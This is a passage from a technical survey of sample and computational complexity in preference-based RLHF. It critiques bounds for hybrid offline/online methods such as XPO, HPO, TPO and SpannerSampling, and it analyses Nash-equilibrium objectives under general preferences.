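1. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from a comparison policy, and request a label.
2. Draw $\gamma$ pairs at random, with replacement, from the old dataset and combine them with all the new comparisons so far.
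3. Minimize the DPO loss on the combined data plus XPO's exploration bonus, computed on unlabelled responses from the comparison policy.

With $\gamma=0$, this is XPO. Let $S_\gamma$ measure how often a policy can fit all the earlier comparisons and still have a badly wrong implicit reward on its own responses. Old comparisons are further data that the policy has to fit, so they can only reduce $S_\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap in $J_\beta$ after $T$ new labels is at most of order

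$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{(1+\gamma/T)\,S_\gamma\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\log T}{T}}.$$

The theorem does not require the old data to cover the optimal policy. Comparisons between poor responses also help, as long as they provide information about features that good responses share.

For linear rewards, Bose and colleagues define $d_{\text{hyb}}$ as the number of directions in which the old data have variance below order $1/T$. With $\gamma$ of order $T$, they state a bound on the gap of order $R_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{d\,d_{\text{hyb}}/T}$, up to logarithms. This cannot be right as stated, because if the old data cover every direction, $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is zero and the gap would have to be zero however few old labels there are.

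The proof has two problems. The first is that it bounds $S_\gamma$ by $2\sum_i\log\big(1+4T/(\gamma\lambda_i)\big)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the old data in direction $i$ plus a small constant, then drops the terms for covered directions. At $\gamma=T$ those terms are $\log(1+4/\lambda_i)$. Feature differences have length at most 2 here, so the variances sum to at most 4. If eight of ten directions are equally covered, each covered direction adds at least about 2.2, and each uncovered one adds 10.6 at $T=10{,}000$ and $V_{\max}=1$. Covering the eight directions reduces the sum from 106 to about 39 at best, a factor of 2.7, whereas dropping their terms would reduce it by a factor of five. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks the terms for covered directions but increases the factor $1+\gamma/T$, and the product never falls below order $d$. The argument therefore gives only the usual $d/\sqrt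 T$, up to logarithms.

The second problem is that the number of old labels, $n_{\text{off}}$, does not appear in the bound. Drawing 10,000 pairs from a dataset of 100 repeats the same label noise a hundred times, so the analysis makes sense only when $\gamma$ is at most about $n_{\text{off}}$.

### Do the bounds describe the same problems?

Bose and colleagues compare their upper bound with two lower bounds. For every offline method there is a problem on which its gap is at least of order $d/\sqrt n$ after $n$ labels, and the same holds for every online method. Both results come from linear bandits through the Gumbel argument. Each lower bound uses its own problem and its own $\beta$, while the hybrid bound depends on the particular dataset, so even a correct bound of order $\sqrt{d\,d_{\text{hyb}}/T}$ would not by itself show that hybrid learning beats both offline and online learning on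 the same problem.

The linear argument above can separate hybrid learners from both online and offline learners on a common set of problems. Each problem is hard for online learners and comes with a very large dataset that misses $k$ directions. An online learner ignores the dataset and still needs order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels. An offline learner keeps whatever error the missing directions cause, however large the dataset is. A hybrid learner needs order $dk/\varepsilon^2$ new labels. This separation counts only new labels, and the old dataset may contain more labels than the online learner needs in total.

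The HPO experiment does count both offline and online labels. It used a simulated problem with 500 responses, 100 reward features and 500 offline comparisons from the reference policy. At equal total numbers of labels, HPO had a smaller gap than online DPO, online VPO and the offline methods. This result is better than the theory predicts, but each online update took only 20 gradient steps, so differences in optimization may explain part of it.

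### Expert demonstrations

Many teams also have written examples of good behaviour. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use such demonstrations to limit what the online learner tries. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, works in three steps:

1. Fit a policy that imitates the $n$ demonstrations, and estimate how the environment behaves.
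2. Keep only policies whose trajectories are distributed similarly to the imitator's, within a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.
3. Choose informative pairs of policies from this set and request preference labels on their trajectories.

Any two policies in the set have similar average features, so no comparison can cause much regret. Ignoring constants that depend on the size of the problem, the total regret in plain reward is at most of order

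$$\sqrt{T\log\Big(1+\frac Tn\Big)} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}},$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability with which the expert visits any state and action at a given step. For fixed $T$, the bound tends to zero as $n$ grows.

This limit is less impressive than it sounds because the theorem assumes an optimal expert. A learner that used the imitator in every round, with no preference labels, would have regret of order $T/\sqrt n$. The table compares the two for $T=10{,}000$ and $\gamma_{\min}=0.01$.

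| Demonstrations | BRIDGE | Imitation alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 315 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 10 |

Preference labels improve the bound only when demonstrations are scarce relative to $T$. The omitted constants also matter. With ten states, four actions, ten steps and 10,000 demonstrations, the theoretical radius is about 27 at 90% confidence. The radius limits the Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed $\sqrt2$, so the set excludes no policy until there are roughly a million demonstrations.

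Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE in two small discrete environments and two simulated robot tasks, with 20 random seeds. It had lower cumulative regret than imitation alone or online preference learning alone in all four. The advantage shrank when the demonstrations were worse. Too small a radius can also exclude the optimal policy. BRIDGE assumes that the expert is optimal, which for language models removes much of the reason for collecting preferences.

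### Labels from a different rater

Old labels may come from people whose preferences differ from those of current users. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) models this with two parameters, $s$ and $b$. The rater judges by a reward vector $\vartheta$ equal to the true $\theta^*$ plus Gaussian error with standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate. The rater prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(b\langle\vartheta,z\rangle)$, where $z$ is the feature difference between the responses and a larger $b$ means a more careful rater.

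Their algorithm, warmPref-PS, turns the old comparisons into a probability distribution over $\theta^*$. In each online round it draws one reward vector from this distribution, picks the best response under it, observes a numerical score rather than a comparison, and updates the distribution. Agnihotri's later thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), extends the approach to sequential problems with trajectory comparisons.

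More labels average out carelessness, but they only make the estimate of $\vartheta$ more precise. With $s=0.5$, even an infinite old dataset leaves a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate of $\theta^*$. Four new scores with noise of standard deviation 1, or 16 comparisons of nearly equal responses from the right person, would give the same precision.

The regret bound uses a set $U$ of responses that contains the best one with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. Apart from terms that vanish with $\epsilon$, the regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{T\,|U|\log|U|}$. With 100 responses and $T=1{,}000$, this expression is about 680 if $U$ contains all of them and 90 if it contains five. However, the proof includes in $U$ every response that won at least one offline comparison or never appeared in the offline data. A poor response with a 0.7% chance of winning each comparison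 has about an even chance of being in $U$ after 100 comparisons. If the raters' level of care is fixed, a very large dataset therefore makes $U$ useless for the bound, even though the algorithm would benefit from the data.

Agnihotri and colleagues also give a formula for how many old labels identify the better of two responses when $s$ is close to zero. With no prior preference for either response and $b$ times the reward gap equal to 0.1, the formula gives 29 labels for 95% confidence. That would be enough if all 29 agreed, but a majority vote of 29 labels is right only 61% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 1,100 labels.

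In the main comparison, warmPref-PS did better than offline DPO and IPO when the optimal policy was far from the reference policy. But warmPref-PS also received new scores that the offline methods did not, so this comparison does not measure the benefit of modelling the rater.

### Imperfect reward models

Existing reward models are another source of prior knowledge. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, use them to suggest responses, while people still provide the labels. A good source policy should cover the optimal policy, and under a KL penalty its value shows whether it does. With rewards in $[0,R_{\max}]$, every candidate policy $\pi$ satisfies

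$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}\left[\frac{\pi^*_\beta}{\pi}\right] \le 1 + g\big(e^{2R_{\max}/\beta}\big)\,\frac{J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi)}{\beta}, \qquad g(u)=\frac{(u-1)^2}{u-1-\log u}.$$

To prove this, let $u=\pi^*_\beta/\pi$. The left side equals $1+\mathbb{E}_\pi[(u-1)^2]$, and the gap divided by $\beta$ is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*_\beta$, which equals $\mathbb{E}_\pi[u-1-\log u]$. The function $g$ is the ratio of the two integrands and increases with $u$, which is at most $e^{2R_{\max}/\beta}$ because both policies are within a factor $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ of the reference policy.

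At $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=1$, a source policy with a gap of 0.1 has a coefficient of at most 1.9. At $\beta=0.25$, the coefficient for the same gap can be as high as about 1,200. Without a penalty, a small gap no longer limits the coefficient, because a policy that always gives the second-best answer can be almost optimal and never produce the best one.

The algorithm, transfer policy optimization (TPO), uses XPO for ordinary exploration in a small share of its rounds. In the others, it uses the policy with the highest estimated value among the $W$ policies that are optimal for the source reward models and one policy that an offline method fits to all the labels so far. If the best source policy has gap $\Delta$, TPO's regret in $J_\beta$ is of order $W\sqrt T$ until about $W^2/\Delta^2$ rounds, or about 1,600 labels with four reward models and $\Delta=0.1$. XPO's regret is of order $\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}T}$,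 so TPO has the better early bound when $C_{\text{cov}}$ exceeds $W^2$.

Eventually TPO's regret is of order $\sqrt T$ with no factor for the number of responses or source models, because TPO comes to rely on the policy fitted to its own data. This requires the average gap to fall below about $\beta/g$. If the average gap is $1/\sqrt T$, it falls below this threshold after about 90 labels at $\beta=1$ but only after about 140 million at $\beta=0.25$. The later results on greedy sampling improve the $\sqrt T$ to a logarithm, also with a factor exponential in $1/\beta$.

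For language models, Huang and colleagues replace the value estimates with win rates against the current policy, which are easier to measure. They trained an 80-million-parameter T5 model to summarize news articles, using a larger reward model instead of human labellers. The sources were two text-similarity scores and two larger T5 models. They report that the method was effective and can be combined with DPO, IPO or XPO. However, this setup favours transfer because the small model had stronger models to learn from.

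### When old data do not help

Old data may cover the wrong region. If all good responses have the same value along the eight covered directions in the first example, those directions don't affect which response is best. An online learner that only needs to find the best response would not have collected labels for those directions, so the old data don't reduce the number of labels it needs.

Old labels can make the reward estimate worse if they come from labellers with different preferences. Suppose 10,000 old labels in one direction come from people whose reward weight is 0.5 too high, and the team adds 400 new labels. Fitting all the labels together leaves an error of about 0.48, while the new labels alone would give a standard error of 0.1. The team would need 40,000 new labels to reduce the bias to 0.1. HPO also combines old and new comparisons in one likelihood, with no term for a difference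 between labellers.

The harm from a biased reward model depends on how it is used. In TPO it is used only to propose responses, so a biased one wastes some labels before the learner stops using it. If it is used to label responses instead, the learner inherits its bias, and generating more labels with the same model does not remove that bias.

A team can check its old labels by collecting a few new ones on the same kinds of pairs. In a direction where gaps are small, 64 new labels give a standard error of 0.25, so a bias of 0.5 would be two standard errors from zero. Confirming that the old labels are accurate to within 0.1 would take at least 400 new labels per direction, as many as it would take to estimate the weight from scratch.

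## The computational cost of exploration

Label bounds like those for XPO, HPO and TPO do not account for computation. But a learner that explores has to find the responses whose labels would be most informative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so it cannot check them all. A small label bound is useful only if the learner can find those responses without checking every possibility.

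### Maximizing a bonus over policies

Optimistic algorithms for sequential problems pick the policy with the highest sum of estimated value and exploration bonus. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, explain why this step is hard. Their learner knows the transition probabilities but sees only one score per trajectory, the sum of its rewards. Let $u_\pi$ be the vector of expected visits that policy $\pi$ makes to each pair of state and action. The learner has to solve

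$$\max_\pi\ \langle\hat r,u_\pi\rangle + \eta\,\|u_\pi\|_{V^{-1}},$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $V$ is the matrix built from past trajectories and $\eta$ is the confidence radius.

Dynamic programming maximizes the first term by working backwards from the last step. This works because the value of continuing from a state does not depend on how the learner got there. The bonus lacks this property because the amount each visit adds depends on all the other visits. For example, if $V$ is the identity matrix, two expected visits to one pair give a bonus of $2\eta$, while one expected visit to each of two pairs gives about $1.4\eta$.

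The bonus is a convex function of $u_\pi$, so some deterministic policy attains the maximum. But with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps there are $A^{SH}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{60}$ for ten states, four actions and ten steps. Maximizing the first term alone by dynamic programming takes on the order of 4,000 operations for a problem of that size. Efroni and colleagues call the full problem intractable because maximizing a convex function is NP-hard in general. They do not prove that this maximization is NP-hard, so an efficient specialized method may still exist.

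They avoid this problem with Thompson sampling. The learner adds Gaussian noise to $\hat r$, with more noise in directions where it has little data, and finds the best policy for the noisy reward by dynamic programming. In the same example, this takes on the order of 70,000 operations per trajectory. The regret bound after $T$ trajectories rises from $SAH\sqrt T$ to $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt T$, a factor of about six in the example.

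### Minimizing XPO's loss

XPO, which Xie and colleagues describe as practical, replaces the search over policies with a differentiable loss. A team can run gradient descent on this loss, but the guarantee on the number of preference labels applies to the policy that minimizes it, which gradient descent may not find.

Linear softmax policies can again serve as the example, this time with $\theta$ as the reward weights, so that $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta)$. The DPO loss is convex in $\theta$ because the implicit reward differences are linear in it. XPO adds $\alpha$ times the log probability of reference responses, and each log probability contains $-\log Z_\theta(x)$, which is concave in $\theta$, so the total loss may not be convex. Near the reference policy, the downward curvature of the added term equals $\alpha/\beta^2$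 times the covariance of the features, while the curvature of the DPO loss does not depend on $\beta$. For a fixed $\alpha$, the loss therefore moves further from convexity as $\beta$ falls, which is also when exploration matters most.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) shows that XPO's loss is hard to minimize in the worst case, which non-convexity alone would not imply. The result covers every method that draws its responses from linear softmax policies and requests feedback on every response it draws, including online DPO and XPO. No such method can keep the amount of feedback it needs polynomial in $d$, $1/\beta$ and $1/\varepsilon$ while running in time polynomial in $d$, $e^{1/\beta}$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The result assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, an unproven conjecture that some logic problems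 take exponential time even for randomized algorithms.

The proof encodes such a logic problem in the features. Each response represents a clause of a formula, and the true $\theta^*$ represents a true/false assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. A softmax policy puts nearly all its probability on one uninformative response unless its own $\theta$ satisfies a large share of the clauses. Finding a policy that often samples informative responses therefore requires approximately solving the logic problem. Since XPO needs little feedback, its optimization step must be the slow part on these problems.

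### Drawing a response before labelling it

A learner can access a language model's responses mainly by sampling them. Foster and colleagues therefore measure computation by counting calls to a sampling oracle. In the weak version, each call returns one response from the reference policy, along with that response's features. In the strong version, the learner may choose any $\theta$ and sample from $\pi_\theta$. The learner knows nothing about a response's features until a call returns that response. The learner requests feedback separately and receives a numerical score.

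Let $C$ be the largest probability ratio between $\pi^*_\beta$ and the reference policy. With rewards in $[0,1]$, any method that reaches a small constant gap in $J_\beta$ on every problem must either request feedback on at least an eighth of all possible responses or make at least order

$$\min\big(e^{\beta^2d/2},\ e^{1/(2\beta)},\ C\big)$$

calls to the strong oracle. This is a bound on responses drawn, and therefore on run time, but it places no such limit on feedback. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim and colleagues) restates it as a number of samples that any learner needs, which is correct only if "samples" means responses drawn and not labels.

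The hard problem has one prompt and one hidden response with reward 1, while all other responses have reward 0. At $\beta=0.05$, the reference policy gives the hidden response with probability $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, and otherwise gives one common response. The hidden response's feature vector is an unknown unit vector $\theta^*$, and all other responses have feature vector zero. The learner can draw from the reference policy about 22,000 times, or it can guess directions $\theta$ until one is close enough to $\theta^*$ to make the hidden response likely. In high dimensions a random guess is almost perpendicular to $\theta^*$, so the number of guesses needed is exponential in $\beta^2d$.

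XPO's label guarantee and this bound can both hold, even though XPO draws only two responses per round, because the exact minimizer of XPO's loss uses information that no draw has provided. Suppose the first comparison is between two copies of the common response. Only the bonus then affects the fit. It favors a low probability for the common response, and that probability is lowest at $\theta=\theta^*$. After this single uninformative label, the next policy gives the hidden response more than 99.99% of the time. All the information about $\theta^*$ came from $Z_\theta$, which sums over every response, including those the learner has never seen. A learner that estimates the gradient of $\log Z_\theta$ from samples gets an estimate of zero until it draws the hidden response. XPO's theorem counts the label but not the work of computing this sum.

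The strong-oracle bound is modest for ordinary feature dimensions. At $d=4{,}096$, its maximum is about 3,000 draws, ignoring constants, at $\beta=1/16$. The bound also assumes that the learner does not see log probabilities, which language models report. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that log probabilities could reveal more. In this example, exact log probabilities of the common response under different $\theta$ would be enough to find $\theta^*$. The argument for the weak oracle is simpler and does not depend on a large dimension. The learner has to draw the hidden response from the reference policy or guess it from the list of all responses.

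### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs only the weak oracle. It draws many responses and requests feedback on few:

1. For each of a set of prompts, draw many pairs of responses from the reference policy. Request feedback on the first pair whose width exceeds a threshold $\nu$, then move to the next prompt.
2. Fit the reward to all feedback so far.
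3. For a new prompt, draw one response from the reference policy and another from the KL-regularized optimum for the fitted reward, treating the reward difference between the two as zero if their width exceeds $\nu$.
4. Request feedback on this pair and go back to step 2. After the last round, return one of the policies from step 3 at random.

The first step uses the same threshold rule as algorithms that skip labels on well-understood pairs, so it selects at most about $d/\nu^2$ pairs, up to logarithmic factors. Extra draws make it less likely that the data miss a direction the optimal policy uses. The part of this probability that depends on coverage is of order $C$ divided by the number of pairs drawn per prompt. For $C=10{,}000$, drawing a million pairs per prompt reduces it to about 1% without changing the feedback bound.

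Step 3 uses rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference policy and keeps each with a probability that grows with its estimated reward. Setting uncertain differences to zero limits the number of draws needed. Otherwise, an overestimated reward on a poorly covered response could make the target policy so different from the reference that the sampler would reject almost every draw. The threshold is small enough that errors on the remaining pairs stay below about $\beta$, so rejection sampling takes only order $C$ draws for most prompts.

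| Method | Scores needed for a gap of $\varepsilon$ in $J_\beta$ | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | At least order $C$ in the worst case | Two draws per round |
| XPO | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Two draws per round, plus an optimization that can be intractable |
| SpannerSampling | $R_{\max}^2d^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ for $\varepsilon\le\beta$ | $C R_{\max}^2/\beta^2$ draws, times the square of the number of scores |

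Using preference labels increases the amount of feedback SpannerSampling needs by a factor exponential in $R_{\max}$. The hardness result for XPO does not apply to SpannerSampling because it filters the responses it draws and explores with policies outside the softmax class.

Polynomial run time can still be far too long. With $d=10$, $R_{\max}=1$, $\beta=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C=10{,}000$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs 100,000 scores and $10^{16}$ draws. Each answer from the policy it returns also takes about 10,000 draws from the reference policy.

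Exploring token by token can reduce the dependence on coverage, since the probability ratio for a whole response can be exponentially larger than the ratio for any single token. A second algorithm by Foster and colleagues learns backwards from the last token and collects informative partial responses. The number of draws it needs is polynomial in the largest single-token ratio. It requires the optimal policy to be a linear softmax at every token, a condition that linear rewards do not guarantee. The other factors in its bound are much worse than SpannerSampling's, and the paper presents the algorithm as a proof of concept.

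### Random rewards and batches of queries

Thompson sampling also works with preference labels. Wu and Sun's randomized algorithm assumes linear transitions, but Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow any environment in which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find a good policy for a given reward. Their basic method repeats four steps:

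1. Fit the reward weights $\hat\theta$ to all labels by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw random weights $\tilde\theta$ from a Gaussian centred on $\hat\theta$ with covariance $\eta^2V^{-1}$.
3. Run the reinforcement learning algorithm with $\tilde\theta$ as the reward.
4. Request a label on one trajectory from the new policy and one from the previous policy.

The proof shows that each Gaussian draw has at least about an 8.6% chance of being as optimistic as the most favourable reward in the confidence ellipsoid. This happens often enough to keep the learner exploring, so no step has to maximize a bonus. Sampling increases the regret by a factor of $\sqrt d$, because a Gaussian draw in $d$ dimensions typically lands about $\sqrt d$ times as far from $\hat\theta$ as the edge of the ellipsoid. The resulting regret is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

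If only the final policy matters, the learner centres the Gaussian on zero, so that it explores without favouring good policies. On the order of $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ labels are then enough for a gap of $\varepsilon$ in plain reward. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare this with the reward-agnostic method of Zhan and colleagues, which needs on the order of $(S^2Ad+\kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ labels and an intractable maximization. With $d=10$, $\kappa=9.5$, ten states and four actions, and ignoring constants, the bound is about $9{,}500/\varepsilon^2$ for the tractable method and $13{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ for the intractable one, so the tractable method does not necessarily have the larger bound.

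A second version collects labels in batches. It gathers unlabelled pairs of trajectories until labelling them all would multiply the determinant of $V$ by a fixed factor. A greedy D-optimal design then picks pairs from the batch and stops early once they provide as much information, measured by the determinant, as labelling every pair once. Labellers can work on the whole batch at the same time. The number of batches is of order $d\log T$, or roughly 100 when $d=10$, there are 10,000 rounds, the determinant doubles each time and feature sums have length at most 1. The regret bound grows only by a constant factor. The design does not improve the worst-case number of labels, because the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues shows that regret of order $\sqrt T$ still requires order $T$ labels.

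The main experiment used a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, with labels from the simulator's reward function. The reinforcement learning algorithm was PPO, run for 30 training steps in each of 30 rounds. Over ten runs, both versions did about as well as PPO trained on the true reward. The version with batches and a design reached the highest reward and used far fewer labels than the basic one. The experiment included no competing preference method, and performance on a cart with a pole is weak evidence about searching through text.

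For text, the difficulty lies in step 3, where the theorem assumes a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward weights. In the problem with one hidden response, such an algorithm would return that response for about half of all random $\tilde\theta$, so the learner would need only a few calls. But PPO improves a policy using responses the policy has sampled, so it would first have to sample the hidden response. Good coverage by the reference policy may therefore be unnecessary for learning from few labels but still necessary for doing so in a feasible amount of time.

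This matters more the rarer the good response is. Suppose each response costs a tenth of a cent to generate. If the reference policy produces a good response once in 10,000 tries, finding one costs about \$10, which may be acceptable if it saves many labels. If it produces one only once in a billion tries, finding it costs about \$1 million, before any labelling.

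## Preferences that no single reward function explains

Almost every bound so far, whether on labels or on computation, assumes that one reward function generates all the labels. Pooled labels can violate this even if every labeller is consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. No reward function can produce this cycle.

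A Bradley-Terry fit still produces a reward, but that reward depends on which pairs the team labels. If the reference policy gives B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, the maximum likelihood reward of A is about 0.48 above B's and 0.96 above C's. The fit predicts that A beats C 72% of the time, but A actually loses to C 67% of the time. If the reference policy gives A 80% of the time instead, C gets the highest reward.

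It is less clear how common such cycles are in real feedback. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites evidence of cycles in human decisions and notes that fitted reward models predict only about 70% of labels correctly. But accuracy that low does not require cycles, since even a perfect Bradley-Terry model would predict only 73% of labels correctly if every reward gap were 1. Ye, Xiong and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also trained a model that reads both responses and predicts the winner directly. This model, built on LLaMA3 8B, identified the better response in 94.8% of reasoning pairs on a standard benchmark, compared with 87.8% for a reward model trained on the same data. The two did about equally well on ordinary chat. Reasoning pairs usually have a correct answer, so the improvement probably comes from seeing both responses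 together rather than from representing cycles.

### A policy that no rival beats

Without a reward, one can still ask for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. Let $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. The von Neumann winner is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison, so neither can gain by changing only their own policy. Such a policy always exists if policies can be random. In the cycle above, this policy gives each response a third of the time. If A beat B 90% of the time, B beat C 70% and C beat A 60%, it would give A, B and C with probabilities 0.29, 0.14 and 0.57. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy that always gives the response with the highest reward is a von Neumann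 winner.

Ye and colleagues add the usual KL penalty for both players:

$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2) = P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy, and its value is $1/2$. The equilibrium satisfies $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(P(y\succ\pi^*)/\beta\big)$, so a response's win rate against $\pi^*$ replaces its reward. The gap of a policy $\hat\pi$ is $1/2-\min_{\pi'}J(\hat\pi,\pi')$. When $\beta$ is negligible, a gap of $\varepsilon$ means that $\hat\pi$ wins at least $1/2-\varepsilon$ of its comparisons against any other policy. Minimizing this gap differs from maximizing $J_\beta$ even under the Bradley-Terry model, because win probabilities are not proportional to reward differences. Ye and colleagues note that replacing $P$ with the log odds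 of winning would recover the reward-based problem.

### Why the data must cover the rivals

When a reward function explains the preferences and the learner is pessimistic, offline data only have to cover the optimal policy. An example with a different set of three responses shows why that coverage is not enough for general preferences. The entries are the win rates of the first response in each pair.

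| Comparison | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 50% |
| A against C | 75% | 0% |
| B against C | 0% | 75% |

Always answering A is a von Neumann winner in problem 1, and always answering B is one in problem 2. If the reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, both winners have a single-policy coverage coefficient of only 2. But every informative label compares A with B, and each wins with probability 1/2 in both problems, so no amount of data can tell the two problems apart. If the learner mixes A and B equally, C beats it 62.5% of the time. The safest policy gives each response a third of the time, and some rival still beats it in 58% of comparisons.

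Under the Bradley-Terry model, this could not happen, because a tie between A and B would mean that they have equal rewards and therefore equal win rates against C. A learner that matched the reward of the best covered response would also match its win rate against every other response, including those that never appear in the data.

Cui and Du (2022) first proved that covering the equilibrium strategy alone is insufficient in two-player games (*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*). Their examples do not apply directly to preferences, where both players choose from the same responses and $P(y\succ y')+P(y'\succ y)=1$. Huang and colleagues therefore constructed a pair of preference problems with a coverage coefficient of at most 2. For any number of labels, every learner has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 on one of the two problems, so the strongest rival wins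 at least 53% of comparisons on average.

The condition that Cui and Du propose instead is unilateral coverage, under which the data must cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible rival. Huang and colleagues measure it by

$$C_{\text{uni}} = \max_{\pi}\max_{x,y,y'}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

If one of 1,000 responses beats all the others, the data only need to cover the 999 pairs that include it, out of 499,500 in total. This means they must cover even poor responses. If the winner has reference probability 0.5 and a terrible response has probability 0.001, the single-policy coefficient is 2, but $C_{\text{uni}}$ is 2,000.

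Unilateral coverage is necessary in the worst case but not for every problem. Huang and colleagues extend their $\chi$PO method to general preferences by fitting a preference function and then repeatedly improving the policy against itself. Their bound requires only that, for any policy the learner might return, the data cover some competing policy that does nearly as well against it as the strongest competitor does.

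A KL penalty also weakens some rivals. If the reference policy gave C with probability 0.001 in the example, a rival that always answered C would incur a penalty of 0.69 at $\beta=0.1$, more than the 0.5 it could gain by winning every comparison. At $\beta=0.01$ the penalty falls to 0.07, so the rival could again gain more from winning than it loses to the penalty.

### Offline learning with and without pessimism

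Ye and colleagues' offline algorithm works like FREEHAND, the pessimistic method for general reward models, but uses preference functions instead of rewards. It returns the policy with the highest worst-case value across all preference functions that fit the data and all rival policies.

The only uncertainty left in the proof is about how $\pi^*$ compares with one rival, the strongest under the pessimistic estimate. That rival isn't known in advance, so the coefficient $C$ in the theorem is the maximum over all rivals. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ after $32\,C\log(N/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ labels, where $N$ is the number of candidate preference functions. For $C=10$, $N=1{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 317,000 labels. The bound has no separate factor of $\kappa$ because the gap is measured in win probability, but $C$ may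 itself depend on the slope of the logistic function.

Ye and colleagues doubt that real datasets have good coverage. They cite RLHF runs in which the average probability ratio between the trained model and the starting model exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. But their coefficient $C$ compares prediction errors, so it can be much smaller than these ratios.

Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, obtain a faster rate with a simpler algorithm. It fits the payoffs $2P-1$ by least squares and returns the equilibrium of the estimated game, without any allowance for uncertainty. Under unilateral coverage, its duality gap is at most of order

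$$\Big(\frac1\beta+\frac1{\beta^3}\Big)\frac{C_{\text{uni}}\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $C_{\text{uni}}$ is based on prediction errors instead of probability ratios. Halving the gap therefore takes twice as many labels, not four times as many.

Pessimism usually protects the learner from errors on its own policy. In a preference game, those errors cancel. Let $D$ be the matrix of errors in the estimated payoffs for one prompt. Swapping two responses reverses the sign of their payoff, so $D$ is skew-symmetric and $v^\top Dv=0$ for every vector $v$. Combining the optimality conditions for the estimated equilibrium $\hat\pi$ and the true one gives

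$$\beta\,\|\hat\pi-\pi^*\|_1^2 \;\le\; (\hat\pi-\pi^*)^\top D\,\hat\pi \;=\; (\hat\pi-\pi^*)^\top D\,\pi^*.$$

Only errors in comparisons with $\pi^*$ remain, and unilateral coverage controls them. If the largest such error is $s$, the two policies differ by at most $s/\beta$. The loss against the best rival is quadratic in the resulting errors, of order $(s+s/\beta)^2/\beta$, which gives the factor $1/\beta^3$.

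Because of that factor, if we treat the coverage coefficients as equal and ignore constants, the new bound is smaller than the $1/\varepsilon^2$ bound only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1 at $\beta=0.5$, and below 0.001 at $\beta=0.1$. In the reward-based problem, the fast rate begins at $\varepsilon\approx\beta$.

Wu and colleagues proved a $1/\varepsilon$ rate for greedy learning under general preferences before Zhang and colleagues proved what they describe as the first guarantee without pessimism for these games. Wu and colleagues' result needs coverage only of the reference policy, because the penalty keeps the equilibrium and its strongest competing policies within a fixed factor of the reference policy. However, their bound includes a factor of up to $e^{8/\beta}$, which is about 9 million at $\beta=0.5$, compared with 10 for $1/\beta+1/\beta^3$.

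Computing an exact equilibrium is impractical for a language model, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse self-play. Each update raises the probability of responses estimated to be preferred over the current policy's, while pulling the policy back towards the reference. After $K$ updates, the extra error is of order $1/(\beta\sqrt K)$. The updates require no new labels.

### Choosing rivals online

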